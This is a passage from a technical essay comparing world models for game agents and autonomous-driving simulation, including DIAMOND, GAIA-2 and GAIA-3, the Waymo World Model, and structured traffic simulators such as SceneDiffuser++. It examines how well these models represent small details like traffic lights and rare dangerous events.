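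In *Asterix*, enemies and rewards differ by only a few pixels, but the player must avoid one and collect the other. This is the closest Atari equivalent to a traffic light changing between red and green. DIAMOND scored more than four times as much as IRIS in that game and about twice as much in *Road Runner*. DIAMOND has less than half as many parameters as IRIS and runs its network 3 times per frame rather than 16, so extra computation does not explain its higher scores.

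### How much of the lead is due to detail

DIAMOND and STORM are level on the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. The ordinary mean depends heavily on a few games in which agents far outscore people. *Breakout* alone accounts for about four-fifths of DIAMOND's lead over STORM in this mean. Without it, DIAMOND's mean is 1.34 and STORM's is 1.30. Details matter in *Breakout*, so this fits the argument, but it is weak evidence about the other 25 games.

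The comparison with IRIS is stronger because the two agents have similar policies and both learn from generated images. But *Asterix*, *Breakout* and *Road Runner* together account for only about a third of DIAMOND's lead over IRIS. The rest comes from games such as *Gopher* and *Krull*, where the paper does not show that details made the difference. The two world models also differ in other ways, including network type, training loss and history length. Alonso and colleagues say only that the gains likely follow from better modelling of details.

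Pixel detail was not enough for DIAMOND to do well in *Bank Heist*. It scored 20, barely above the 14 of random play, though IRIS had reached 283 there with more codes.

### Later agents with discrete codes

If discrete codes were the problem, agents that use them should have trouble with small objects. Burchi and Timofte (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers*, tested this in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft with 22 achievements. They found that DreamerV3's reconstructed images often left out diamonds and the arrows that skeletons shoot. Their own agent, EMERALD, also uses discrete codes, but has 32 of them at each position of a four-by-four grid. Each code has 32 possible values, so a frame gets 2,560 bits, compared with 160 for a single set of 32 codes.

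EMERALD scored 31.8 per cent with the single set and 58.1 per cent with the grid, compared with 50.5 per cent for human experts. The error in its reconstructed images was almost three-quarters lower with the grid. The grid version also used a different method to predict the codes, which may explain part of the improvement, but the result is still good evidence that a policy benefits when its world model keeps small objects. The evidence against discrete codes themselves is weak, because the grid version still used them, only in larger numbers.

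Accurate images were not enough for a high score in Crafter either. When Burchi and Timofte combined the grid with DreamerV3's older memory network, the reconstruction error was slightly lower than EMERALD's, but the score was only 40.4 per cent. DIAMOND's model, which has four frames of memory, hallucinated when they tried it on Crafter.

Reproducing details accurately does not always require more bits. *Delta-IRIS*, the agent in *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), encodes what has changed since the previous frame, so it needs only four codes per frame. These carry 40 bits, compared with 160 for the version of IRIS it was tested against. On the worst 1 per cent of test frames, Delta-IRIS made only minor errors, while IRIS failed to reproduce the frames accurately.

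On Atari 100k, other agents have since overtaken DIAMOND. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports a mean score of 1.57 and a median of 0.71, compared with 1.46 and 0.37 for DIAMOND. Small differences between papers' tables are not very meaningful, however, because DreamerV3's mean score is 1.10 in the DIAMOND paper and 1.25 in the DyMoDreamer paper.

*JEDI* (Lim, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a world model needs pixels at all. It kept DIAMOND's setup as far as possible but moved the diffusion into a continuous latent a twelfth the size of the image. The encoder learns only from predicting the next latent, the reward and the end of the game, so it never has to reproduce the image. This makes JEDI an example of prediction in feature space. Its mean score was 1.450 against DIAMOND's 1.459, and training took 38 hours instead of 98. It gained most in games where DIAMOND had done badly. The paper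 reports the better of two settings for each game, which somewhat inflates JEDI's score. The result still counts against the idea that a world model must draw every detail, since a policy needs the information that a detail carries, and a latent may hold that information without a picture.

Lim and colleagues also point out that all the Atari 100k games are deterministic. The next frame is uncertain only because of things the screen does not show, such as an opponent's next move. The benchmark is therefore a limited test of how a model handles a lamp that could be either colour.

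In driving, the second version of Wayve's GAIA world model did replace discrete codes with continuous latents, but these still compress the image.

### Training inside a finished model

DIAMOND's scores come from alternating between real play and practice inside the model, so if the policy starts to exploit an error in the model, the next batch of real frames can correct it. A driving company can't easily do the same, because it would have to send half-trained policies onto the road.

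Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) removed this correction in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. They trained DIAMOND and four other agents in the usual way, froze the finished world models, and trained new policies entirely inside them. A game of *Pong* ends when one side reaches 21 points, so results run from −21 to 21. The original DIAMOND policy averaged 19.7 in the real game, and the new policy averaged −9.6. The other four agents also did much worse, and two scored about −21. In rollouts from the frozen models, balls vanished or changed direction for no reason, and in one from DIAMOND the player's paddle disappeared.

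The researchers suspected that the ball was too small to receive enough weight in training. They therefore added a term to the loss,

(sum of squared errors over the ball's pixels) / (number of those values),

which depends on how well the model draws the ball and not on how large it is. An automatic segmentation tool marked the ball in each training frame. The team then trained new world models with and without this term on the same recorded games, froze them, and trained the same kind of policy in each.

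| World model | *Pong* result without the ball term | With the ball term |
|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

This is probably the most direct evidence that drawing a small object better produces a better policy. DIAMOND, which works in pixels, improved by nearly nine points, so working in pixels does not guarantee enough attention to small objects. The size of the gains is uncertain because each model had only three training runs, with large differences between them, and the researchers chose the weight of the new term by its results on the same test.

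Every policy still scored far below 21. STORM did not improve, because its main fault was the paddle's poor response to the player's actions. Lu and colleagues also note that their method requires someone to name the important objects in advance and can't cover rules that have no location in the image. *Pong* requires naming only one object, whereas a list for driving could start with lamps, pedestrians and brake lights, and it would be hard to know when it was complete.

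Developers can also keep correcting the world model. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes World-VLA-Loop, a robotics system that feeds the updated policy's rollouts back into the world model, because a fixed simulator fails most often in situations that only the updated policy reaches.

An agent can still learn well without returning to the real environment. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. Training inside its world model also worked better than behaviour cloning. The model has 2 billion parameters, compared with at most about 220 million in the *Pong* study, and its tokenizer represents each frame with 256 tokens. Of these game results, this one is closest to the situation of a driving company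 with a large archive of recordings, and it again suggests that compression is acceptable if enough information survives.

### From games to roads

Alonso and colleagues also trained a larger version of DIAMOND's diffusion model on 87 hours of recorded play from one map of the shooting game *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*. People could play inside the model with a keyboard and mouse. It usually stayed stable for hundreds of frames, but was more likely to drift in parts of the map that players seldom visited. When players walked up to a wall, it sometimes lost track of their location and generated a different weapon or another part of the map. It also let players jump again in mid-air, because the recordings contained too few such attempts for it to learn that they have no effect.

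These observations are informal and come without error rates, but they matter for simulating rare events on the road. A world model is least reliable where it has the least training data, and events such as a wrong-way driver are rare in that data. More detailed images would not help if the model has not learned what happens next.

The *Counter-Strike* model also saved computation by predicting frames of only 56 by 30 pixels, which a second diffusion model enlarged to 280 by 150. With a road camera that has a 60-degree view, a pedestrian 100 metres away would be less than one pixel tall in the smaller frame, so the second model would have to generate most of the person's visible form.

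An appendix to the DIAMOND paper applies the diffusion model to driving. The team trained it on 3.6 hours of daytime video from US motorways and compared its output with real video, using a statistical distance for which lower is better. DIAMOND scored 80, compared with 277 for IRIS with 64 codes, 369 for IRIS with 16 codes, and 734 for DreamerV3. However, when the researchers commanded the car to slow down, the model often slowed all the surrounding traffic too.

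They did not train a driving policy in this model, and they could hardly have tested their remark about traffic lights and pedestrians with this data. They had cut the first and last five minutes of each drive to remove the trips to and from the motorway, which would have included most of the traffic lights and pedestrians. The frames were also only 64 pixels wide, so with a 60-degree view, a 20-centimetre lamp would be about half a pixel across at 20 metres and a tenth of a pixel at 100 metres.

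## The view that rare scenes should be generated on demand

Recordings of ordinary driving contain hardly any dangerous events, just as DIAMOND's motorway video contained hardly any traffic lights. Wayve, a London company that develops end-to-end driving software, and Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, want a model that can generate such events on demand. An engineer might request a scene in which a van runs a red light on a wet evening, and the model would generate what the car's sensors would record.

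Supporters of this view value control more than picture quality. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *GAIA-2*, a paper on Wayve's world model of that name, that general video generators aim mainly for realistic and smooth video, while a driving simulator also needs precise control over the road, the weather, other road users and the car itself.

### Too rare to record, too dangerous to stage

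When Wayve launched GAIA-2, it used two US figures to show how rare dangerous events are. As ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported, a crash happens about once every 535,000 miles driven, and only 0.064 per cent of crashes involve a tree. Together these figures give one tree collision every

535,000 / 0.00064 ≈ 836 million miles.

The tree figure looks too low. Americans drive roughly 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that figure would mean only about 3,800 tree collisions annually, or about 75 per state. But the argument does not depend on the exact share. Even if the share were 2 per cent, cars would drive 27 million miles, on average, for each tree collision.

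Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026. At the US average rate, that distance would include about 370 crashes, but most likely none with a tree. However, a larger fleet meets rare events more often. Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week, and Waymo reports that they meet "one in a million events" weekly. A company of that size will already have recordings of many unusual events. Its engineers can still use a generator to repeat an event and vary it, for example by making a car cut across three lanes of a freeway faster or at night.

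Companies can stage some dangers on a test track, but Wayve argues that track tests cannot capture the complexity of real streets, as James (2025) reports in *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*. Engineers at Baidu, which runs China's largest robotaxi service, gave examples of rare scenes at a company event covered in Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). An arguing couple suddenly lies down in the car's blind spot, or a child darts across the road. Nobody can schedule such events on a public street, and it would be indefensible to try.

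Baidu also argues that road testing is expensive. According to the head of its world-model team, each new version of the driving software must cover more than 700,000 km on real roads with a safety driver, without meeting a dangerous situation, before it can carry passengers. A new city requires further testing. Yet 700,000 km (about 435,000 miles) is less than the average distance between US crashes in Wayve's figures, so even this expensive test would include few of the events that matter most.

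### From GAIA-1 to GAIA-2

Wayve's first world model, GAIA-1 (2023), had about 9 billion parameters and learned from 4,700 hours of driving in London. Its tokenizer turned images into discrete tokens, and a large network learned to predict the next token. As The Decoder explained, language models learn the same task from text. Users could steer the prediction with a written description or the ego vehicle's actions. A video diffusion model then turned the predicted tokens back into images.

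The decoder could fill in a plausible colour that the tokens lacked, so a sharp lamp in the final video was not evidence that the predicting network had tracked the light.

Wayve (2023) promoted GAIA-1 for research and for training and validating driving systems, but it generated only one camera view, and its text and action inputs gave limited control over other road users. GAIA-2 (2025) generates up to five consistent camera views, accepts many more kinds of instruction, and uses continuous latents. Russell and colleagues attribute smoother motion and more accurate reconstruction to the continuous latents, but they report no experiment that changes only the latents.

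### How GAIA-2 compresses and generates video

Each GAIA-2 camera view is 960 pixels wide and 448 high, the size assumed in the earlier calculations of pedestrians and lamps. The tokenizer has one latent position for every block of 32 by 32 pixels and eight frames, and stores 64 numbers at each position. For 24 frames from one camera, the sizes before and after compression are:

24 × 448 × 960 × 3 = 30,965,760 numbers

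3 × 14 × 30 × 64 = 80,640 numbers

This is a 384-fold reduction. Most similar models shrink the image only eightfold in each direction and store fewer numbers per position, typically 16. Wayve chose fewer positions with more numbers in each to save computation, since the generating network has to relate positions to one another. Two seconds of video from five cameras takes 12,600 positions, compared with about 200,000 if the image were shrunk eightfold in each direction. The disadvantage is that each position has to represent more of the scene. A pedestrian 100 metres away covers about 6 per cent of the pixels in one block. If a traffic light changes during the block's eight frames, about a third of a second, the same 64 numbers also have to encode the change.

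Wayve trained the tokenizer to reproduce real video, scoring it on pixel errors and visual similarity. Another loss term pushed the latents towards the features of DINOv2, an existing vision network, so that similar objects would have similar latents. Wayve then retrained the decoder against a second network trained to distinguish the decoder's output from real video, which makes the images look sharper.

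The world model itself is a transformer with 8.4 billion parameters that Wayve trained by flow matching, the method that comma.ai uses. Here τ runs the other way, so τ = 1 means a clean latent. If x stands for the true future latents, ε for the noise and x_τ for their mixture, the network f learns to minimise

L = E ‖(x − ε) − f(x_τ, past latents, actions, conditions, τ)‖².

The choice of τ during training determines what the network learns to do. In four-fifths of the examples, a typical mixture is about 62 per cent video. In the remaining fifth, it is about 5 per cent video, so almost none of the future is visible and the network has to infer the scene's layout and motion. GAIA-2 generates video in 50 steps.

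Wayve also varied the network's task, which was to generate a scene from nothing in 70 per cent of cases, continue a recorded clip in 20 per cent, and fill in a masked part of the image in 10 per cent. An engineer can therefore invent a street, change what happens next in a real drive, or add a road user to existing video.

The training data consisted of about 25 million two-second clips from the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany. Wayve balanced the selection so that combinations of conditions, such as a certain kind of weather and light in a certain country, were well represented.

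That is about 13,900 hours if the clips do not overlap. At an assumed average speed of 20 mph, it amounts to 278,000 miles of driving, or about half a crash at the average US rate. This estimate is very rough, and Wayve may have selected eventful clips. Still, it shows that the rarity argument also applies to the generator, and that GAIA-2 has to assemble a crash from the ordinary driving in its training data. Russell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to include more footage of rare and safety-critical events in future versions.

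### Asking for a dangerous scene

GAIA-2 accepts several kinds of conditioning, and an engineer can use any combination of them.

| Input | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Actions | The ego vehicle's speed and curvature |
| 3D boxes | Position, orientation, size and type of other road users |
| Labels | Country, weather, time of day, speed limit, lanes, crossings, type of junction, traffic lights and their state |
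| CLIP embedding | A general description, taken from text or an image |
| Scenario embedding | A summary of a driving situation, taken from Wayve's own driving model |
| Camera settings | Lens, position and angle of each camera |

In training, Wayve hid each of these inputs 80 per cent of the time, so the model learned to fill in whatever the user leaves out. An engineer who asks for a pedestrian and a wet road without specifying the traffic light will therefore get whatever light is likely under the model. An explicit request is also less precise for a light than for a car. A car is specified by a box at a position in the image, but Russell and colleagues put the state of the traffic lights among the scene-level labels, along with the weather, and do not describe a way to assign a colour to a particular lamp. Such a label may not be enough to specify a junction where the left-turn light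 is red and the main light is green.

Engineers can make the ego vehicle cause the danger by giving the model an action that no sensible driver would take. In one example, they gave GAIA-2 a few frames of a real drive and an instruction to steer right, into oncoming traffic. They did not specify the speed, so that the model could produce several outcomes. In the one they describe, the ego vehicle slowed as it veered across the road, and an oncoming car swerved to avoid it.

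A real oncoming car might not have swerved. Human drivers avoid most collisions, so a model trained on recordings of their driving could easily show other people getting out of the way too often. Wayve's other example goes further beyond the data. When given high speed and a sharp curve, GAIA-2 generated a drive off the road and into a field or forest. Russell and colleagues present this as a sign of how far the model can generalise, but no recording exists that could confirm what it generated.

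Steering and speed commands also need careful scaling, because curvature varies a thousandfold between a gentle bend and a tight turn. Wayve converts each value y with

symlog(y) = sign(y) × log(1 + s|y|) / log(1 + s|y_max|).

For curvature, s is 1,000 and the maximum is 0.1 per metre. A bend with a radius of one kilometre has a curvature of 0.001 per metre, which this scale converts to 0.15. Dividing by the maximum would have given 0.01, which could more easily have had little effect on the network's output.

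The engineer places boxes in the scene to make another road user cause the danger, and the model draws a suitable vehicle or person in each box. A box that stops abruptly in front of the ego vehicle produces an emergency stop, and one that crosses the junction at speed becomes a driver ignoring the right of way. During training, an automatic detector supplied the boxes, and Wayve randomly omitted some boxes and some of their properties. A user can therefore specify a car's position and leave its orientation to the model. The engineer can also mask part of a real video and have the model insert a road user there, leaving the rest of the recording unchanged.

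A bounding box gives a cyclist's position and heading, but not whether she is looking over her shoulder or holding out an arm, so the model fills in those details too.

Unusual requests can fail because the model prefers ordinary scenes. Wayve's remedy is classifier-free guidance, a standard technique for diffusion models and their relatives. At each step, the network makes one prediction with the request, c, and another without it, u. The sampler then moves in the direction

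u + s × (c − u),

where s is the guidance scale. With s = 1, the result is simply c. Suppose that for one number in the latent the network predicts 0.2 without the request and 0.5 with it. At a scale of 5, the sampler uses 0.2 + 5 × 0.3 = 1.7, which exaggerates the difference that the request makes. GAIA-2 does not use guidance by default. For rare events and odd arrangements of road users, Wayve turns it on with a scale between 2 and 20. When the request consists of boxes, the engineers can apply guidance only at the positions the boxes cover, so the rest of the street stays normal.

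Guidance has a side effect that matters for subtle scenes. Roughly speaking, it makes the probability of a video proportional to

p(video) × p(request | video)^s.

Strong guidance may replace the half-hidden pedestrians that make a scene difficult with fully visible ones. For example, a video of a pedestrian in full view might fit the request "a pedestrian" with probability 0.9, and an equally common video of a pedestrian half hidden by a van might fit it with probability 0.3. Without extra guidance, the model would produce the first video three times as often as the second. At a guidance scale of 5, it would produce it 243 times as often. Wayve's paper does not examine this effect, but it would be worth checking before anyone used such scenes as a test.

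Engineers can also make safer changes to a real drive. They add some noise to the latents of a recorded video, then use GAIA-2 to remove it, guided by a different label such as snow or night. The ego vehicle's path and the layout of the scene stay the same, so one recording can become several. This adds variety in conditions but not more dangerous events.

### GAIA-2's published metrics

Wayve's paper reports the training loss on unseen data and four measures of GAIA-2's output, calculated on 1,024 generated samples, but none of them checks traffic lights.

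Two of the measures compare the general appearance of real and generated images. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and Fréchet DINO Distance each pass many images through an existing vision network, then summarise the resulting features of each set by a mean m and a covariance matrix C. The distance between the real set and the generated set is

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means that the two sets are more alike.

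Because the formula compares whole sets, it cannot detect an error in a particular video. Suppose a generator swapped red and green traffic lights in every scene. If both colours were equally common, the overall mix would be almost the same as in real video, and the score would barely change. FID also loses small details because its network takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, in which a lamp 100 metres away would be about half a pixel across. The DINO version works at close to full resolution, and Russell and colleagues found it less noisy.

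Fréchet Video Motion Distance does something similar with the movement of tracked points. It can reveal cars that slide or jitter, but not a lamp that changes colour, because the lamp does not move.

The fourth measure tests whether road users appear where the engineer requested. A segmentation network outlines the vehicles and people in the generated video, and the score is the area where the outline and the requested box overlap, divided by the total area they cover. This is the only one of the four measures that compares a video with its request. It checks road users but not signals, and a van can score well whether its brake lights are on or off.

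All four measures improved during training. The loss on unseen data agreed best with people's judgements of the videos, but people were judging how the videos looked. Wayve could run a simple equivalent test for traffic lights by requesting a red light in a thousand scenes, applying a reliable detector to the results, and counting how many lights were red and stayed red. The paper reports no such count, although it shows a light turning green to match a requested speed profile.

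### GAIA-3

Wayve launched GAIA-3 in December 2025, and it appears to be the company's newest world model as of late 2026. James reports that it has 15 billion parameters, a tokenizer twice as large as GAIA-2's, and ten times as much training data, drawn from several continents. By the same rough estimate as before, that much driving would still include only about five crashes.

The main change is that Wayve designed GAIA-3 to evaluate driving systems, for which a controlled comparison is more useful than an impressive video. GAIA-3 can turn an ordinary situation into a dangerous one, so that engineers can see how the driving policy would have coped. It can show the same scene through the cameras of a different vehicle, which helps when a policy moves from a car to a van. It can also change a scene's appearance without changing its content. If the policy then behaves differently, engineers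 have found a weakness. Yang and colleagues' test with darker, bluish images used the same idea.

Wayve also describes sharper images with richer texture, especially on road signs. Such small details can change what a car should do, but the announcement gives no figures for the improvement. Wayve claims that early simulated tests closely match its road results and that it has to reject far fewer synthetic tests than before. It is working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to establish whether generative world models are valid tools for safety evaluation.

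### Events the fleet never saw

A company whose own recordings contain too few dangerous events can train a model on other people's video. Waymo took this approach with the Waymo World Model, which it announced in February 2026. The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that generates interactive three-dimensional environments. Google DeepMind trained Genie 3 on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then adapted it for driving with further training, so that it produces lidar data as well as camera images.

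Waymo argues that most driving simulators learn only from the developer's own road data, which covers a limited range of situations. Genie 3's training data includes many things that Waymo's cars have not encountered. Waymo's announcement shows generated scenes with a tornado, an elephant, a lion, a tumbleweed the size of a car, and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. It also shows more ordinary dangers, including a truck facing the wrong way and blocking the road, and a car ahead with badly secured furniture on its roof.

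The idea is plausible. The model can learn what an elephant looks like and how it walks from general video, and what a street looks like from Waymo's cameras. It can then combine them, so nobody has to record an elephant on a street in Phoenix. General video can also teach the model how people run, how objects fall and how water moves.

Lidar is harder to generate because Waymo's fleet has presumably never scanned an elephant, so the model has to infer the laser returns from paired camera and lidar data for cars, people and buildings. This may work well for a solid animal, because the returns depend mainly on shape. Water is more difficult, since a flat wet surface can reflect a laser beam away from the sensor. Waymo's announcement includes an example of a flooded cul-de-sac, but no comparison of generated lidar with a real scan.

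It is also unclear how much general video helps with small details. An elephant is large, and a driver should respond to any large animal in the road in much the same way. A worker's hand signal or a temporary traffic light at a building site takes up far fewer pixels, and its meaning depends on local rules that are not explained in the video. General video probably teaches a model more about what such things look like than about when they appear and how a driver should respond to them.

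Engineers control the Waymo World Model in three ways. They can give it driving actions, for instance to find out whether the car could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can change the scene's layout, including the road, other road users and the state of traffic signals. They can also use plain language to set the weather and time of day or to describe an entirely new scene. A simulation can also start as a replay of a real event and continue with generated images, as in Waymo's example of a car that avoids a wrong-way driver.

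Another feature converts ordinary video, for example from a phone or dashcam, into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded. Waymo considers this its most realistic method because it starts from real footage. The published examples are scenic drives in Norway, Utah and California. The method could presumably also convert dashcam videos of crashes, which would give Waymo access to real accidents that its own cars never encountered.

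A scene generated on demand has no human drive to compare the car's performance with, so it has to be judged another way. Waymo uses an AI system called the Critic, which looks for unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable driving both in simulation and on the road. Waymo says this keeps the driving system from evaluating itself.

Waymo's announcement does not give the model's size, the data used to adapt it, or any measure of accuracy, such as how often a signal shows the state that the engineer requested or how often simulated and real drives lead to the same result. The examples show that the model can produce a convincing elephant, but not how often it fails. A separate version can run longer scenes with much less computation, but Waymo gives no figures for this either.

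*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's next general world model in October, with better physics and more natural human motion. Both would be useful in a driving simulator, particularly for simulating pedestrians.

### Starting from a recorded near miss

*World Engine* (2026) describes a more cautious way to produce rare scenes. It searches real recordings for moments where its driving policy would have failed, then creates variations of those moments instead of having a model invent events.

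The developers first train a policy to imitate human drivers. They then run its plan for each recorded situation in a simple simulator made of boxes and a map, where the other vehicles follow their recorded paths. They keep the situations in which the plan leads to a collision or leaves the road. Some of these failures may not be caused by the policy, because a recorded car can drive into it without braking. But the search takes little compute and finds situations that are difficult for this policy.

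Next, they use Gaussian splatting to rebuild each situation as a three-dimensional scene with separate, movable vehicles and pedestrians. A diffusion model then generates new paths for the other road users, working with positions rather than images. Engineers can control the model by setting a destination for a vehicle, such as a point just in front of the ego vehicle. They can also score paths during generation and favour those that come close to a collision. One recorded situation can produce hundreds of versions, with cooperative, hesitant or aggressive drivers.

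This method avoids some of the problems of GAIA-2 and the Waymo World Model. The street, the signs and the position of each traffic light come from a real place, so a generator can't get them wrong. The danger comes from the movement of other road users, which developers can check more easily than the pixels of a video. However, the method covers a narrower range of events. *World Engine* can turn a near miss into a crash but can't produce a tornado, because every scene has to begin with something that a car recorded and stay close to the car's route.

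The developers also support the basic argument for generating rare scenes. In their experiments, adding more ordinary driving data improved performance less and less in rare, dangerous situations.

### Choosing what to generate

By late 2026, large robotaxi companies were using generated worlds extensively. Baidu launched Apollo World in November and was already using it to train its robotaxis, according to a news-agency story, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis* (2026). The model supplies camera and lidar data in real time and can simulate up to 100,000 km of driving a day. At that rate, it could simulate in a week the 700,000 km that each software version drives on real roads. Gasgoo reports that Baidu wants the simulated traffic to react to the car, and judges a world model by whether a car can complete whole trips in it.

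More simulated driving helps only if it includes the right situations. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column about world models and roadworks, describes two 2026 Waymo recalls that illustrate the difficulty. In May, Waymo recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some could fail to avoid flooded parts of the road. In June, it recalled 3,871 because some could enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at high speed.

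Three months before the first recall, Waymo published its generated video of a flooded street. The recall shows that being able to generate an event is not enough to make a car handle it safely. It does not prove that the world model was at fault, because Waymo may not have tested the affected software on such scenes, or the generated scenes may have differed from the floods its cars met.

The DoNews column points out that floods and roadworks are not exotic, and that familiar elements can combine with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that nobody tested. In the construction-zone recall, for example, some cars may not have recognised that the road was closed, while others may have entered the zone because they prioritised avoiding a different risk. A generated scene with a row of cones could reveal the first fault. An engineer would have to request the cones and the other hazard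 together to reveal the second, and would need some reason to think of that combination.

The column proposes turning every failure on the road into new scenes for training and testing. *World Engine* does much the same with failures it finds in recorded drives. Both methods can generate many scenes from one failure, but a car has to experience that failure first.

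## The view that signals, people and their reactions need no photographic picture

*World Engine* works out how other road users will move before it renders any images. A simulator can also leave out images. If the car's decision depends on whether a light is red, the simulator can store "red" and avoid the risk of drawing the wrong colour. Some researchers therefore simulate an explicit list of lights and road users. Others predict the internal features of a neural network instead of pixels. A third group generates video but cares most about whether the surrounding traffic reacts sensibly to the car.

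### Lights as entries in an array

*SceneDiffuser++* (Tan, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) presents a Waymo traffic simulator that represents a scene as two arrays of numbers. One array lists each road user's position, heading, size and type at every tenth of a second. The other lists each traffic light's position and state. Both also record validity, which is whether the car's perception system would have reported the object at that moment. A cyclist who passes behind a bus becomes invalid and can become valid again on the other side.

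The model generates both arrays by diffusion in 32 steps, given the map and the recent past. It processes all the rows together, so a vehicle's path can depend on the state of a light. Invalid entries have no true values to learn from, so the researchers set them to zero, left them out of the training loss, and multiplied every generated value by its predicted validity.

This representation avoids the blur that a one-step video model produces. The state of a light is a list of nine numbers, one for each possible state, with 1 for the actual state and −1 for the rest. If a light is equally likely to be red or green, the best single guess under squared error is 0 for red, 0 for green and −1 for every other state, including yellow. Picking the highest score therefore gives red or green, whereas in an image the average of the two could look like a dull yellow. Each light also has its own row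 in the array, so a left-turn light can be red while the main light is green, which GAIA-2's scene-level label may be unable to express.

To test whether the simulated lights change realistically, the researchers counted every change of state between consecutive time steps in a nine-by-nine matrix of old and new states. Yellow should often change to red, for example, but red should not change to yellow. They compared this matrix with one from real driving logs using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. In one-minute simulations, the divergence was between 0.03 and 0.06 for the lights, depending on which planner drove the car, and between 0.22 and 0.31 for the number of road users in the scene. The lights still changed in a realistic order in five-minute simulations, where the divergence was 0.05.

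The matrix leaves out every step in which a light stays the same, because those steps would far outnumber the changes. It therefore can't show how long a light stays green. A simulator whose lights changed every second would score as well as one with normal timing if the colours came in the right order. The matrix also pools all the lights, so it would not reveal a junction where crossing streams of traffic have green at the same time. A separate measure, the share of road users that break traffic-light rules, was further from the logs, at about 0.16 in one-minute simulations and 0.22 in five-minute ones.

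Explicit variables don't guarantee realistic traffic either. SceneDiffuser++ sometimes inserts a vehicle into the path of the simulated car, and its collision rate differed more from the logged rate than those of simpler simulators that never add vehicles. Letting the planner and simulator respond to each other every second instead of every four reduced this problem but did not remove it.

### Roads as graphs

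*VectorWorld* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph instead. Each lane segment is a node that contains 20 points along the lane's centre line. Each road user is a node with a position, speed, heading, size and a short code for its recent motion. Edges record which lane leads into which, and how road users relate to lanes and to one another. Whenever the car approaches the boundary of the last square of road, the simulator adds a new one, 64 metres on a side, generating it in only about 6 milliseconds.

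VectorWorld represents the state of a traffic light as an attribute of a lane, so it is already clear which light applies to which lane. A policy driving in generated video would have to infer this from the picture.

Jiang and colleagues argue that an inconsistent signal can look harmless in a single frame and still disturb a planner. Suppose a lane has a red light, but the simulator has spaced its cars as if they were flowing freely. Each car's position is plausible, so the scene scores well on a measure that evaluates one frame at a time. Once the simulation starts, a planner that obeys the light may brake abruptly in moving traffic, and a developer could mistake this for a fault in the planner.

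The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is a set of example images. Only the version of VectorWorld trained on nuPlan includes traffic-light states, and the closed-loop tests used Waymo data without them. Those tests do include a comparable detail, a vehicle's recent motion history, which is not obvious from a still frame but matters to any planner that uses the past. With these histories added, the simulated car's jerk, a measure of abrupt changes in acceleration, fell from 16.6 to 9.6, and the share of successful one-kilometre drives rose from 47.6 to 51.4 per cent. The scenes with histories also had fewer overlapping vehicles at the start, which may explain part of the improvement.

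A policy can learn something useful without pictures. In replays of recorded Waymo drives, a policy trained in VectorWorld succeeded 75.7 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for one trained on the recordings. A policy trained in another structured simulator reached 74.8 per cent, so the advantage is not specific to VectorWorld.

### What the camera would have missed

None of these tests involves a camera. A simulator that supplies a light's color as an input can't show whether the policy could see that light against a low sun.

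Driving policies can also learn the wrong behavior from an expert with perfect information. *Learning and Evaluating Defensive Driving Honestly*, a September 2026 talk by Andreas Geiger listed in KE:SAI's *Talks*, describes experts in CARLA that know the full state of the simulation. These experts react to hazards that the sensor-based policies learning from them cannot see, so to the learner, the expert sometimes seems to brake for no reason. Geiger reports that matching the expert's knowledge to what the learner can see, along with more detailed route guidance, sharply reduced driving infractions without changing the learner's network.

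Defenders of structured simulators can answer with the same idea, by simulating what the car would have perceived as well as what was there. SceneDiffuser++ already does some of this. Its validity entries cover hidden road users, and one of its nine light states is "unknown", for a light whose position is visible but whose colour is not. A developer could also add errors to the simulated lights at about the rate the real perception system makes them.

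However, a simulation would need to reproduce how errors cluster over time as well as their overall rate. Suppose the perception system misreads a lamp in 10 per cent of frames and the policy takes a majority vote over five frames. If the errors are independent, the vote is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If they all have the same cause, such as glare lasting several seconds, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time. To know which case applies, a developer needs real images or very good simulated ones.

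A developer can also keep the structured scene and have a video generator draw it, as OmniDreams does with its schematic. This brings back all the difficulties of drawing a small lamp, but the structured scene specifies that the lamp should be red, so a detector can check each generated frame against it.

The case for structured simulators is strongest for faults that don't come from perception. The *DriveZero* policy sometimes ran red lights even though it received their state as a clean label, so better pictures would not have helped.

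### Predicting features instead of pixels

An explicit list contains only what its designers thought of. SceneDiffuser++, for example, has no entry for a police officer's raised hand. A learned representation could include the hand without anyone naming it, and still leave out most of the camera image.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, made the best-known case for this in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Much of what a camera records is both unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact movement of leaves on a roadside tree. A model that predicts pixels has to account for every leaf. LeCun proposes that a network should encode the present observation x and the future observation y, and then predict only the encoding of the future. In simplified form, the training loss is

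L = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²,

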